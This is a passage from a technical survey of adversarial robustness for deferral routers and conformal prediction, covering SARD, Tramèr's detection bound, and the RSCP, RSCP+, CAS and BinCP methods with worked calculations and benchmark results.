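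Training on a surrogate is useful only if it also reduces the loss that matters. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if driving its average loss to the minimum also drives the average of the real loss to its minimum. Montreuil and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a surrogate closely related to SARD's. In the logarithmic version, and with no restriction on the possible routers and models, it is

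excess robust deferral loss ≤ ε₀ + 0.69 · ε₁

where ε₀ is the main model's distance from the best possible model and ε₁ is the distance of the router's surrogate loss from its minimum. If these are 0.05 and 0.10, the robust deferral loss is within about 0.12 of the best achievable.

The best achievable loss may be high, and the bound doesn't show that any particular case reaches the right agent. The bound also applies to the exact worst case in the perturbation ball, which PGD only approximates. The guarantee is even weaker for SARD's own loss, because the bound compares that loss with the minimum of the related surrogate. That minimum is never larger than the minimum of SARD's loss and may be smaller, so the difference can stay above zero even after perfect training.

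### Attacks on the router

Montreuil and colleagues tested SARD on CIFAR-100 with a main model and three simulated experts, which specialized in 58, 47 and 5 of the 100 classes. Each expert was correct 94% of the time on its own classes and guessed at random on the others. They compared SARD with an earlier router by Mao and colleagues, which was trained without attacks. They limited perturbations to 8/255 per pixel.

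| Attack | Accuracy of the targeted agent alone | Earlier router | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | – | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards the main model | 61.0% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Towards expert 1 | 53.9% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.1% | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards expert 3 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Under the first three targeted attacks, the earlier router's accuracy almost exactly matches that of the targeted agent, which suggests that the attacker could send nearly every case to the agent of their choice. SARD mostly prevents this but lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.8 points.

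The main model gets 61.0% on its own, and it would keep that score under attack because the experiment assumes that attacks leave the agents unaffected. Compared with using the main model alone, SARD scores six points higher on clean images but eleven points lower under the untargeted attack, so its router is worth having only if such attacks are fairly rare.

SARD reduced performance on clean data less in the other two tests. On house-price prediction, its clean error matched the earlier method's 0.17 and never exceeded 0.18 under attack, while the earlier method's error rose as high as 0.41. On an object-detection benchmark, average precision under the untargeted attack fell from 43.9 to 39.0 with SARD and from 44.4 to 9.7 without it.

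A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumption that only the router is vulnerable. It studies systems that learn to predict and defer together. For classification, a single network has one output per class and one per expert, so CIFAR-100 with three experts would need 103 outputs. The highest output determines whether the system gives a label or defers, and to whom. One perturbation can make the network choose a wrong class, block a useful deferral or cause a needless one. The defence extends SARD's approach by considering a separate perturbation for every output, and it has a similar consistency guarantee. In experiments on image classification and tabular regression, it improved robustness to both kinds of attack with competitive clean accuracy.

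### Why rejection is not much easier than classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, given unlimited computing time, a system that may reject altered images can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as one that must label them correctly. Rejection seems easier because the system only has to detect that something is wrong.

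Tramèr's detector is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would make no errors.

Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an image, including one that an attacker may have altered.

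1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose that z is within ε/2 of a clean image x on which the detector is robust at distance ε. A label from step 1 must be correct, because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search in step 2 must find an accepted image, because x is within ε/2 of z. Any image w that the search returns is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so its label is also correct. The classifier is therefore robust on x at distance ε/2, and its robust error rate is no higher than the detector's at ε. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

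The reverse construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image z whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of z. This lowers accuracy on clean data, because the detector answers correctly only on images where the classifier was robust.

Both constructions are impractical because nobody knows how to efficiently search the whole ball around an image for a neural network. Tramèr argues that they are still informative, because they need no extra training data and evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. An implausibly good result for a detector therefore implies an equally implausible classifier. For example, if a CIFAR-10 detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, an inefficient classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. The best classifier at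 the time had about 79%.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a straight-line distance of 2.9 between images. The implied classifier would have 75% at 1.45, where the best real one had 30%. Certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proven, behave as the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

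The limit is less severe for a system whose operator can handle many deferrals. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system defers 200 and gets 8 wrong. Tramèr counts both as errors, which gives an error rate of 20.8% before any attack, but an operator with enough reviewers would not count the deferrals. The theorem rules out a detector that answers nearly all clean inputs and also stops nearly all attacks, unless an equally good classifier exists at half the distance.

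Tramèr's measure also doesn't capture the damage done by ACE. A wrong answer that the system had deferred already counted as an error before the attack raised its confidence, and a correct answer that the attack pushes below the threshold doesn't count as an error. The robust error rate in the example would therefore stay at 20.8% while the selective risk rose from 1% to 8.5%. Robustness in Tramèr's sense doesn't guarantee that the risk measured at an operating point will hold under attack.

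The proof also works only for distance measures that obey the triangle inequality. It does not cover abstention guarantees for arbitrary inputs or attacks that place stickers on an object. The size of a sticker is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it changes.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many of the detectors that Tramèr examined had been tested only against fixed attacks. A detector might reject images that produce unusual activity inside the network. Existing attacks produce such activity because their designers had no reason to avoid it. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that changes the label while keeping the activity normal. A high detection rate against older attacks is weak evidence of how well the detector will work against an adaptive one.

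*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detection methods and found adversarial images much harder to detect than earlier work had suggested. Many methods failed even against attackers who knew nothing about the specific defence. The paper also found that features researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial images were not.

Adaptive tests can also be too weak. Tramèr describes a detector for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, that reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. The test allowed perturbations larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could recognize as an attack.

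Sournac and colleagues ran AutoAttack and up to 100 steps of PGD against each trained network, a much harder test than replaying old adversarial images. But these attacks are designed to change the predicted label. An attack designed for a selective classifier would search for a wrong label with entropy below the threshold, or would reorder confidence scores as ACE does. The main experiments include neither kind of attack, so EV-AT's resistance to ACE is unknown.

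The attacks in the SARD experiments target the router, so they are adaptive in the most important respect. However, Montreuil and colleagues used PGD both to train the defence and to attack it, and their untargeted attack maximizes a surrogate rather than the number of wrong answers. A harder test would attack each image once per agent, each time trying to route the image to that agent, and count a failure if any attempt reached an agent that answers wrongly. SARD's 49.8% is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack on the router.

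## Conformal prediction with noise-smoothed scores: the first guarantee and its correction

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for test inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration data, a condition that an attacker can break. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated a CIFAR-10 classifier for 90% coverage, using 1 minus the softmax score as the nonconformity score. Coverage was 90% on clean test images but fell to about 30% after a PGD attack on them.

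The classifier, a VGG-19 network, still predicted the correct label for 55% of the attacked images. So for about a quarter of the images, the classifier's top label was correct but the prediction set left it out, because the attack had pushed that label's score above the threshold. Coverage also fell for ResNet classifiers, to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet.

These perturbations were small. Gendler and colleagues measure them by straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they allowed a distance of 0.125 on the two CIFAR benchmarks and 0.25 on ImageNet. Spreading a distance of 0.125 evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image changes each value by 0.0023, a little over half a level in an ordinary image file.

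Randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP) was the first conformal method designed to keep its coverage guarantee under adversarial attacks. The proof of that guarantee turned out to have a gap, and closing it made the prediction sets much larger.

### Averaging the score over random noise

To guarantee coverage under attack, the operator needs a limit on how far a perturbation can move the nonconformity score. Nobody knows a useful limit for an ordinary deep network, so RSCP builds a new score that has one. It starts from any nonconformity score s with values between 0 and 1 and defines

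m(x, y) = the average of s(x + v, y) over random noise v

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(m(x, y))

The noise v adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1 and 0.98 into about 2. If x′ is within distance ε of x, then for every label y

s̃(x′, y) ≤ s̃(x, y) + ε/σ

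The average score can change only slowly because the distributions of noisy images around x and x′ largely overlap. At ε/σ = 0.5, they share about 80% of their probability, so the average of any score can differ between x and x′ by at most about 0.2.

The exact limit comes from the score that rises fastest as the image moves. This score is 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other, and the attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary. If the image x is on the zero side at distance d from the boundary, the noise carries it across with probability Φ(−d/σ). The smoothed score is therefore −d/σ, and moving the image ε closer raises it by ε/σ. Any other score with the same average at x rises by at most this much, a result Gendler and colleagues take from earlier work on smoothed classifiers.

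For example, suppose a label has an average score of 0.6 on the clean image and ε/σ is 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, and the attack can raise this by at most 0.5, to 0.753. Since Φ(0.753) is 0.774, the attack can raise the average score to at most 0.774.

### The raised threshold and its proof

RSCP changes split conformal prediction in two places, the score and the threshold.

1. Compute s̃ for the true label of each clean calibration image.
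2. Set q from these scores as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
3. For a test image x′, which an attacker may have altered, return every label with s̃(x′, y) ≤ q + ε/σ.

For the proof, let x be the clean image behind x′ and y its true label. The clean image is exchangeable with the calibration images, so s̃(x, y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever this holds,

s̃(x′, y) ≤ s̃(x, y) + ε/σ ≤ q + ε/σ

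and the prediction set for x′ contains y. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for any classifier and any attack within distance ε. The system never sees x, but the proof needs only that x exists. Raising the threshold by ε/σ has the same effect as adding ε/σ to every calibration score, so RSCP is a simple case of calibrating on worst-case values.

The operator chooses σ. A larger σ reduces ε/σ but makes the images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that σ = 2ε, which gives ε/σ = 0.5, worked well on all three benchmarks. They trained their classifiers on noisy images because, with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and σ = 0.5, the average prediction set contained nine of the ten labels.

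That training made the CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate. The ordinary ResNet labelled 89.9% of clean test images correctly, while the noise-trained one labelled 75.2% of noisy test images correctly. But under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 26.7%, while the noise-trained network's dropped only to 65.2%.

Most of the practical protection comes from the noise training and the averaging. With the smoothed score and the threshold left at q, coverage under attack was 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet. Raising the threshold brought it above 90%. The attack was designed for smoothed classifiers, but Gendler and colleagues acknowledge that a better one might lower the uncorrected coverage further.

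When nobody attacks, the raised threshold makes RSCP's prediction sets unnecessarily large, and they cover more than 90% of clean images. Gendler and colleagues suggest running a detector of adversarial images first and raising the threshold only when it finds an attack. This would reduce the average set size, but an attacker who evaded the detector would face the ordinary threshold.

The guarantee is also still marginal. When the base score was 1 minus the softmax score, coverage varied greatly among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and some tended to fall below 90%.

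### A lower bound for the uncorrected predictor

An operator may prefer small prediction sets and accept some loss of coverage under attack. Gendler and colleagues give a second theorem for this case, meant to bound the coverage of a predictor that uses the smoothed score but leaves the threshold at q.

An attack can push the true label out of the set only if the label's clean score is already above q − ε/σ. The theorem therefore defines τ as the largest level at which the corresponding calibration score is no higher than q − ε/σ, and τ is the claimed lower bound on coverage. With 99 calibration scores, q = 1.2 and ε/σ = 0.5, the operator counts the scores up to 0.7. If there are 80 of them, the claimed lower bound is 80/100, or 80%.

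Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found a mistake in this theorem. Its proof uses a lemma about conformal coverage at a level fixed in advance, but the operator calculates the level τ from the calibration data. An unrepresentative sample can give a τ that is higher than the real coverage. The mistake resembles overfitting, since the same data determine both the threshold and the estimate of its coverage. According to Massena and colleagues, a 2024 paper on robust conformal prediction makes the same mistake.

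The mistake probably makes little difference to the 2022 experiments on CIFAR, which used about 5,000 calibration images. In a sample of that size, the share of scores below any cutoff is within about two percentage points of its true value with 95% probability. With 99 scores, the gap could easily exceed ten points.

Massena and colleagues repair the bound with a separate evaluation sample. The operator fixes q on the calibration data, then counts how many true labels in the evaluation sample would stay in the prediction set under the worst perturbation. The binomial calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv use for selective risk turns this count into a lower bound on coverage under attack. If 850 of 1,000 evaluation images keep their true label in the set, coverage under attack is at least 83% with 95% confidence. A more careful version of the argument bounds coverage for all perturbation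 sizes at once, so the operator doesn't need to know the attacker's strength in advance.

### The missing sampling error

Both theorems about RSCP assume that the operator knows the average m(x, y) exactly, which would require running the network on every possible noisy version of the image. Gendler and colleagues instead drew 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image, and averaged their scores. They found that using more copies barely changed coverage or set size, and left a bound on the approximation error to future work.

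In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) showed that this omission invalidates the guarantee. Romano and Weng had also worked on the original method. The limit of ε/σ applies to the exact average m, but the system compares an estimate m̂ with the threshold. By chance, the estimate may be too high for the attacked image and too low for the clean one, so the two estimates can differ by more than ε/σ even though the exact averages cannot. RSCP still covered more than 90% of attacked images in Yan and colleagues' tests, so the flaw in the proof did not show up as a failure there.

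One repair is to bound the sampling error of every score. Because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set, all of these bounds must hold at once. Yan and colleagues give the example of 10,000 calibration images whose estimates each stay within their error bound with probability 99.9%. The probability that all of them do is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. The operator would need each bound to hold with a much higher probability, or would need a smaller calibration set.

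They avoid this problem by using the estimate m̂ itself as the nonconformity score. This score is random, since another set of noisy copies would give a different value, but conformal prediction allows that as long as the calibration scores and the clean test score come from the same procedure, which makes them exchangeable. The calibration estimates then need no correction, and sampling error matters only for the test image.

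### Deriving the corrected rule

The corrected method, RSCP+, relies on Hoeffding's inequality. For the average of N independent values between 0 and 1, the probability of exceeding the expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²), and the same limit applies to falling short of it by t or more. Setting this limit equal to a small failure probability β and solving for t gives the error term

b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

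The operator calculates m̂ for the true label of each calibration image and sets q for coverage of 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α. For a clean test image x, its attacked version x′ and the true label y, the proof has four steps.

1. By the ordinary conformal theorem, m̂(x, y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α + 2β.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, m(x, y) ≤ m̂(x, y) + b, except with probability β. Together with step 1, this gives m(x, y) ≤ q + b.
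3. By the smoothing limit, m(x′, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ).
4. By Hoeffding's inequality again, m̂(x′, y) ≤ m(x′, y) + b, except with probability β.

The probabilities of failure add up to at most (α − 2β) + β + β = α. If the system returns every label with

m̂(x′, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ) + b

its coverage under attack is therefore at least 1 − α.

The error term appears twice because the argument goes from an estimate to the exact average on the clean image, then from the exact average to an estimate on the attacked image. The clean estimate is hypothetical, since the system never receives x, but the probability that it is misleading is still at most β.

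Step 4 also requires the system to draw its noise after the attacker has fixed x′. If the attacker could predict the noise, for example because the software always uses the same random seed, they could search for an image whose particular noisy copies have unusually high scores, and Hoeffding's inequality would no longer apply.

### How much the correction costs

Suppose q = 0.6, ε/σ = 0.5, N = 256 and β = 0.001. The error term is

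b = √(6.908 / 512) = 0.116

Adding b to q gives 0.716, and Φ⁻¹(0.716) is 0.571. The attack can raise this to 1.071, and Φ(1.071) is 0.858. Adding b again gives an effective threshold of 0.974, compared with 0.774 if there were no sampling error.

If the base score is 1 minus the softmax score, a label enters the prediction set when its average softmax score over the noisy copies is high enough. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of copies.

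| Noisy copies per image | Error term b | Effective threshold | Lowest average softmax score admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.974 | 0.026 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.876 | 0.124 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.826 | 0.174 |
| Exact average | 0 | 0.774 | 0.226 |

The average softmax scores of all labels sum to one, so at most four labels can reach 0.226. Up to 38 can reach 0.026, so a CIFAR-10 prediction set could contain all ten labels. Halving the error term requires four times as many copies.

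If q is slightly higher, above about 0.64, the effective threshold with 256 copies exceeds 1, the highest possible score. The system then returns every label for every image, which makes the set useless. A noise-trained classifier that gets a quarter of its images wrong probably has a q above this level, since more than 90% of true labels must score below q. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, RSCP+ on its own satisfied the guarantee by returning all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

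Reserving 2β of the error budget has a much smaller effect than the error term. With 4,750 calibration images and α = 0.1, it moves q from the 4,276th smallest score to the 4,286th.

### Transforming the score

Yan and colleagues propose two ways to shrink the oversized sets. Post-training transformation (PTT) changes the base score before averaging, and robust conformal training (RCT) changes the classifier.

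A higher threshold admits the labels whose scores lie just above the old one, so the prediction sets grow more when many scores lie there. If f is the density of the true labels' smoothed scores at the old threshold, raising the threshold by ε/σ adds roughly f · ε/σ to the coverage. The extra coverage does no harm by itself, but the higher threshold also admits false labels. PTT is designed to reduce the number of scores near the threshold in two steps.

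1. Replace each base score by its rank among the scores of 500 held-out images, expressed as a number u between 0 and 1.
2. Replace u by 1 / (1 + e^(−400(u − 0.9))).

The second step acts almost like a switch, turning a rank of 0.89 into 0.02 and a rank of 0.91 into 0.98. The average over noisy copies is therefore close to the share of copies on which an ordinary 90% threshold would exclude the label. This share tends to be near 0 for plausible labels and near 1 for implausible ones, with fewer labels in between.

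The transformed score stays between 0 and 1, so the smoothing limit still holds. The transformation never reverses the order of two scores, so it would not change the prediction sets of conformal prediction without noise. It affects the sets only because the scores are averaged over noise, and it needs no retraining.

Yan and colleagues measured the effect using the original RSCP on CIFAR-10, where the sets are small enough to compare. Raising the threshold increased the average set size from 1.48 to 2.11 labels with the plain score, and from 1.47 to 1.78 with the transformed one. The transformation therefore halved the increase caused by the higher threshold, but barely changed the set size at the original threshold.

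PTT doesn't always help. Yan and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which it makes the sets slightly larger, though they never saw this in their image experiments. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues point out that PTT's benefit often depends on how well the held-out images represent the calibration set.

### Training for small robust sets

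RCT simulates the whole procedure while the classifier is learning. Each batch of training images goes through the following steps.

1. Split the batch into a calibration part and a prediction part.
2. Average the scores over eight noisy copies of each image, and calculate a threshold from the calibration part.
3. Raise the threshold by ε/σ and form prediction sets for the other part.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce a loss that penalizes missing true labels and large sets.

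Sorting scores and deciding whether a label belongs to a set are abrupt operations, so RCT replaces them with smooth approximations that allow gradient-based training. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of these approximations, because the operator calibrates the classifier with RSCP+ after training.

Yan and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which took about 95 minutes for CIFAR-10 on two graphics processors. An existing method that trains classifiers for ordinary conformal prediction took about 50 minutes. Under the original RSCP with the plain score, that method increased the average robust set for CIFAR-10 from 2.11 to 3.50 labels, while RCT reduced it to 1.93. Training for small sets on clean images can therefore lead to larger sets when the operator later averages over noise.

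### Prediction set sizes on three benchmarks

The experiments aimed for 90% coverage with ε/σ = 0.5 and the same perturbation sizes as in 2022. One of the two base scores is 1 minus the softmax score. The other, a cumulative score, adds the softmax scores of all labels ranked above y to a random fraction of y's own. The table gives the average number of labels in a prediction set. The figures for the original RSCP, whose guarantee is not valid, are for attacked images.

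| Benchmark | Base score | Original RSCP | RSCP+ | RSCP+ with PTT | RSCP+ with PTT and RCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 − softmax | 2.11 | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cumulative | 2.75 | 10 | 2.69 | 2.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 − softmax | 14.3 | 100 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cumulative | 16.2 | 100 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet | 1 − softmax | 16.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | not tested |
| ImageNet | Cumulative | 51.7 | 1,000 | 94.7 | not tested |

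On CIFAR-10, PTT turns useless prediction sets into usable ones. RCT doesn't help there and is slightly harmful with the cumulative score, but it helps on CIFAR-100. Adding the 500 held-out images to the calibration data of plain RSCP+ still produced sets containing every label, so PTT's advantage doesn't come from having more data.

On ImageNet, PTT was not enough for the 1 − softmax score. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the Hoeffding error term in step 4 of the proof with one from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which depends on how much the scores of the noisy copies vary instead of allowing for the worst case. With 256 copies and β = 0.001, the Hoeffding term is 0.116. The Bernstein term is 0.070 when every copy has the same score, and it exceeds the Hoeffding term when the standard deviation is above about 0.19. The same change was not possible in step 2 because the system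 does not have the clean image and cannot measure how much the scores of its noisy copies vary.

The new term matters on ImageNet because most of the 1,000 labels are clearly wrong for any given image and score close to 1 on every copy. Such a label enters the set once the value in step 3 passes 0.884 under Hoeffding's inequality, or 0.930 with the Bernstein term. The average set shrank from 1,000 labels to 59.1 with the 1 − softmax score, and from 94.7 to 70.9 with the cumulative score.

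Some of these averages include occasional splits on which the predictor failed completely. Yan and colleagues repeated each experiment on 50 random splits of the data, and the ImageNet average of 59.1 labels has a standard deviation of 135.9. They explain that the predictor sometimes returned every label. The figures are consistent with one split returning all 1,000 labels per image and the other 49 averaging about 40. An operator calibrates only once, so they would get either a fairly informative predictor or one that returns every label.

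Using more noisy copies makes such failures less likely and also shrinks the typical prediction set. With PTT and the 1 − softmax score, going from 256 to 1,024 copies reduced the average set size from 26.1 to 12.4 labels on CIFAR-100 and from 59.1 to 10.3 on ImageNet. In the original experiments, 64 copies took 0.44 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor, compared with 0.10 seconds for ordinary conformal prediction. At the same rate, 1,024 copies would take about seven seconds. Later smoothing methods, such as the one in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), try to avoid this extra computation.

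### The size of the certified ball

Larger perturbations are harder to guard against. When Yan and colleagues raised the allowed perturbation distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.125 to 0.5, and increased the noise in proportion, the average prediction set grew from 2.2 to 5.6 of the ten labels, even with PTT and the Bernstein term.

A distance of 0.5 is still small compared with the attacks in the previous two sections. Many of those could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, which on a CIFAR image adds up to a straight-line distance of as much as 1.74. With σ = 0.25, ε/σ would then be about 7, and the raised threshold would admit almost every label. Keeping ε/σ at 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.5, more than three times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognize the images. Even the corrected guarantee therefore covers a much weaker attacker than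 adversarial training usually faces.

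## Smaller prediction sets from fewer noise samples

RSCP+, the corrected method of Yan and colleagues, needed about 1,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image to reduce its average prediction set to ten labels. Soroush Zargarbashi and Aleksandar Bojchevski, with Mohammad Sadegh Akhondzadeh on two of the papers, have developed three methods that make better use of the copies. CAS (2024) draws 10,000 per image, BinCP (2025) gets usable sets from about 150, and RCP1 (2025) needs only one.

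As with RSCP, the attacker can move a test image by a straight-line distance of at most r (written ε in the previous section), and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

### Bounding the whole distribution of scores

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses the distribution of scores across an image's noisy copies, whereas RSCP uses only their average. An average of 0.6 may come from copies that all score close to 0.6, or from a mixture in which 60% score 1 and 40% score 0. An attack can raise the mixture's average more, because every copy it pushes across the boundary goes from 0 to 1. RSCP's limit has to hold for the mixture too, so at r/σ = 0.5 it allows the average to rise from 0.6 to 0.774, even if all the copies score close to 0.6.

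CAS, short for CDF-aware sets, uses the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the scores, which gives the share F(b) of noisy copies that score at most b. The operator picks several cut points b between 0 and 1. Each copy either scores at most b or doesn't, so the smoothing limit applies to each share separately. An attack can lower F(b) at most to

F′(b) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(b)) − r/σ)

CAS then assumes that every copy scores at the top of its interval. With the cut points in increasing order and 1 as the last of them, this gives

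highest average score under attack = 1 − Σ_j F′(b_j) · (b_{j+1} − b_j)

Suppose the copies' scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, so the average is 0.6, and the operator puts cut points at 0.6 and 0.7. Half the copies score at most 0.6, and an attack with r/σ = 0.5 can lower this share to Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The formula keeps the share scoring at most 0.7 at 100%. The average under attack is therefore at most 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.7 = 0.669, compared with 0.774 for RSCP. With many more cut points, the bound approaches 0.628. If all the scores were 0 or 1, cut points would not tighten the bound, because the average would already determine the whole distribution.

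CAS can apply the bound during calibration. It replaces each calibration image's score with its worst-case value and sets the threshold from these values. This requires computing one bound per calibration image, rather than one for every possible label of each test image, which would be 1,000 per image on ImageNet.

The shares F(b) are estimates from a finite number of copies, so CAS also has to allow for sampling error. It divides a small total failure probability among all the calibration images and all the labels of the test image. Yan and colleagues had avoided this division because it enlarges the error term when there are thousands of calibration images, but the CAS experiments used only 100 to 150. The error term also grows slowly with the number of images. With 150 calibration images and a total failure probability of 1%, each image gets 1/300 of the total, and the error term is about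 1.5 times as large as for a single estimate.

With 10,000 copies and this correction, CAS's prediction sets on CIFAR-10 stayed fairly small on average at distances where RSCP's contained almost all ten labels. With fewer than about 2,000 copies, CAS's sets grow quickly. On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, CAS returned all 1,000 labels.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also generalize Gendler and colleagues' lower bound for a predictor with an uncorrected threshold. Their version contains the same mistake that Massena and colleagues later found in the original bound, but the mistake doesn't affect the CAS prediction sets.

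CAS also handles binary data, such as the word lists that describe papers in a citation network. The noise flips random entries, and the perturbation ball limits how many ones an attacker may add and how many they may delete. Its results on such a network are useful only for comparing methods, because the model had access to the clean network during training. A model with that access could resist every attack by memorizing the clean data.

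### When an attacker alters the calibration data

CAS also gives a guarantee against attackers who tamper with the calibration data. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind for conformal prediction. It assumes that the attacker has altered at most k calibration cases, either by perturbing the inputs within a ball or changing the labels.

The operator has only the altered data and doesn't know which cases were changed. CAS calculates the threshold for every calibration set that the attacker could have started from and uses the highest. The real clean set is one of these, so the chosen threshold is at least as high as the clean set's, and coverage is at least 1 − α.

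A few altered cases do limited harm. Suppose the attacker has altered two of 99 cases. At least 90 of the 92 lowest scores the operator observes belong to unaltered cases, so the 90th smallest clean score can't be higher than the 92nd smallest observed one. Using the 92nd score as the threshold is therefore safe, however drastic the alterations were. With ten altered cases, the operator would need a 100th score, but there are only 99, so the operator would have to return every label.

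CAS can choose a lower threshold than this count alone would allow because it also uses limits on how far each score could have moved. For altered inputs, these limits come from the CDF bound. For altered labels, the original score must be the score of some other label on the same image. Standard software then finds the highest possible threshold in a few minutes by solving an optimization problem.

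On CIFAR-10, one maliciously changed label reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. With the defence, coverage was 90.0% and 90.1% respectively. Guarding against two changed labels increased the average prediction set from 1.41 to 1.62 labels when the calibration data were clean.

Guarding against altered inputs also enlarges the prediction sets only slightly when few inputs are altered. With three altered calibration images, the average set had about 1.8 labels at distances of 0.12 and 0.25 alike. When the attacker could alter every calibration image, the average rose to 3.2 labels at 0.12 and 7.3 at 0.25. In that case, CAS has to raise every calibration score to its worst-case value, as it does against attacks on test images.

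An operator can combine the two defences to guard against attacks on both calibration and test images. Tampering with the training data can make the sets larger but doesn't break the guarantee, which holds for any classifier.

The operator has to choose k and r before calibrating, and the guarantee fails if the attacker altered more cases or moved them further.

### Turning scores into passes and failures

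*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces BinCP, which uses less information about each image than CAS but produces smaller sets. BinCP records only whether each label passes or fails on each noisy copy of the image. A label passes if its nonconformity score on that copy is at most a cutoff τ, and its pass rate is the share of copies on which it passes.

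The operator first picks a required pass rate, which was 60% in the image experiments. The example below uses 99 calibration images, a 90% target and r/σ = 0.5, and ignores sampling error.

1. For each calibration image, compute the true label's score on every noisy copy and find the cutoff at which the label passes on 60% of them.
2. Sort the 99 cutoffs and take the 90th smallest as τ.
3. Calculate how far an attack could lower a pass rate of 60%. The answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5) = Φ(−0.247), or 40.3%.
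4. For a test image, return every label that passes on at least 40.3% of the noisy copies with cutoff τ.

The cutoff from step 1 is a nonconformity score, because a label that fits badly needs a higher cutoff to pass on 60% of the copies. The ordinary conformal theorem therefore guarantees that the clean test image's cutoff is at most τ with probability at least 90%. When this holds, the true label passes on at least 60% of the clean image's copies. After an attack within distance r, it still passes on at least 40.3% of the attacked image's copies, so it stays in the set.

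Step 3 is the only certificate in the procedure. Its result depends on the required pass rate and r/σ, which are the same for every image. CAS, by contrast, has to calculate a bound for each calibration image because each has its own distribution of scores.

BinCP can also use any existing certificate for a yes-or-no classifier. One such certificate measures an attack by the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values and uses noise with few enough possible outcomes to check them all. The pass rates are then exact, so they need no correction for sampling error.

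BinCP doesn't require scores between 0 and 1, so it can work directly with a network's raw outputs. In the tests, however, raw outputs gave larger prediction sets than softmax scores.

### Why fewer noisy copies are enough

BinCP's advantage over CAS comes mostly from the correction for sampling error. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski left out the correction in their ImageNet experiments, the two methods produced sets of similar size. Adding it enlarged CAS's sets a lot but BinCP's only a little.

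The number of passes among independent noisy copies follows a binomial distribution. BinCP can therefore use the Clopper–Pearson interval, the same binomial calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv use to bound selective risk. RSCP+ and CAS average scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, so they need inequalities that hold for every distribution of such scores, and these are usually looser.

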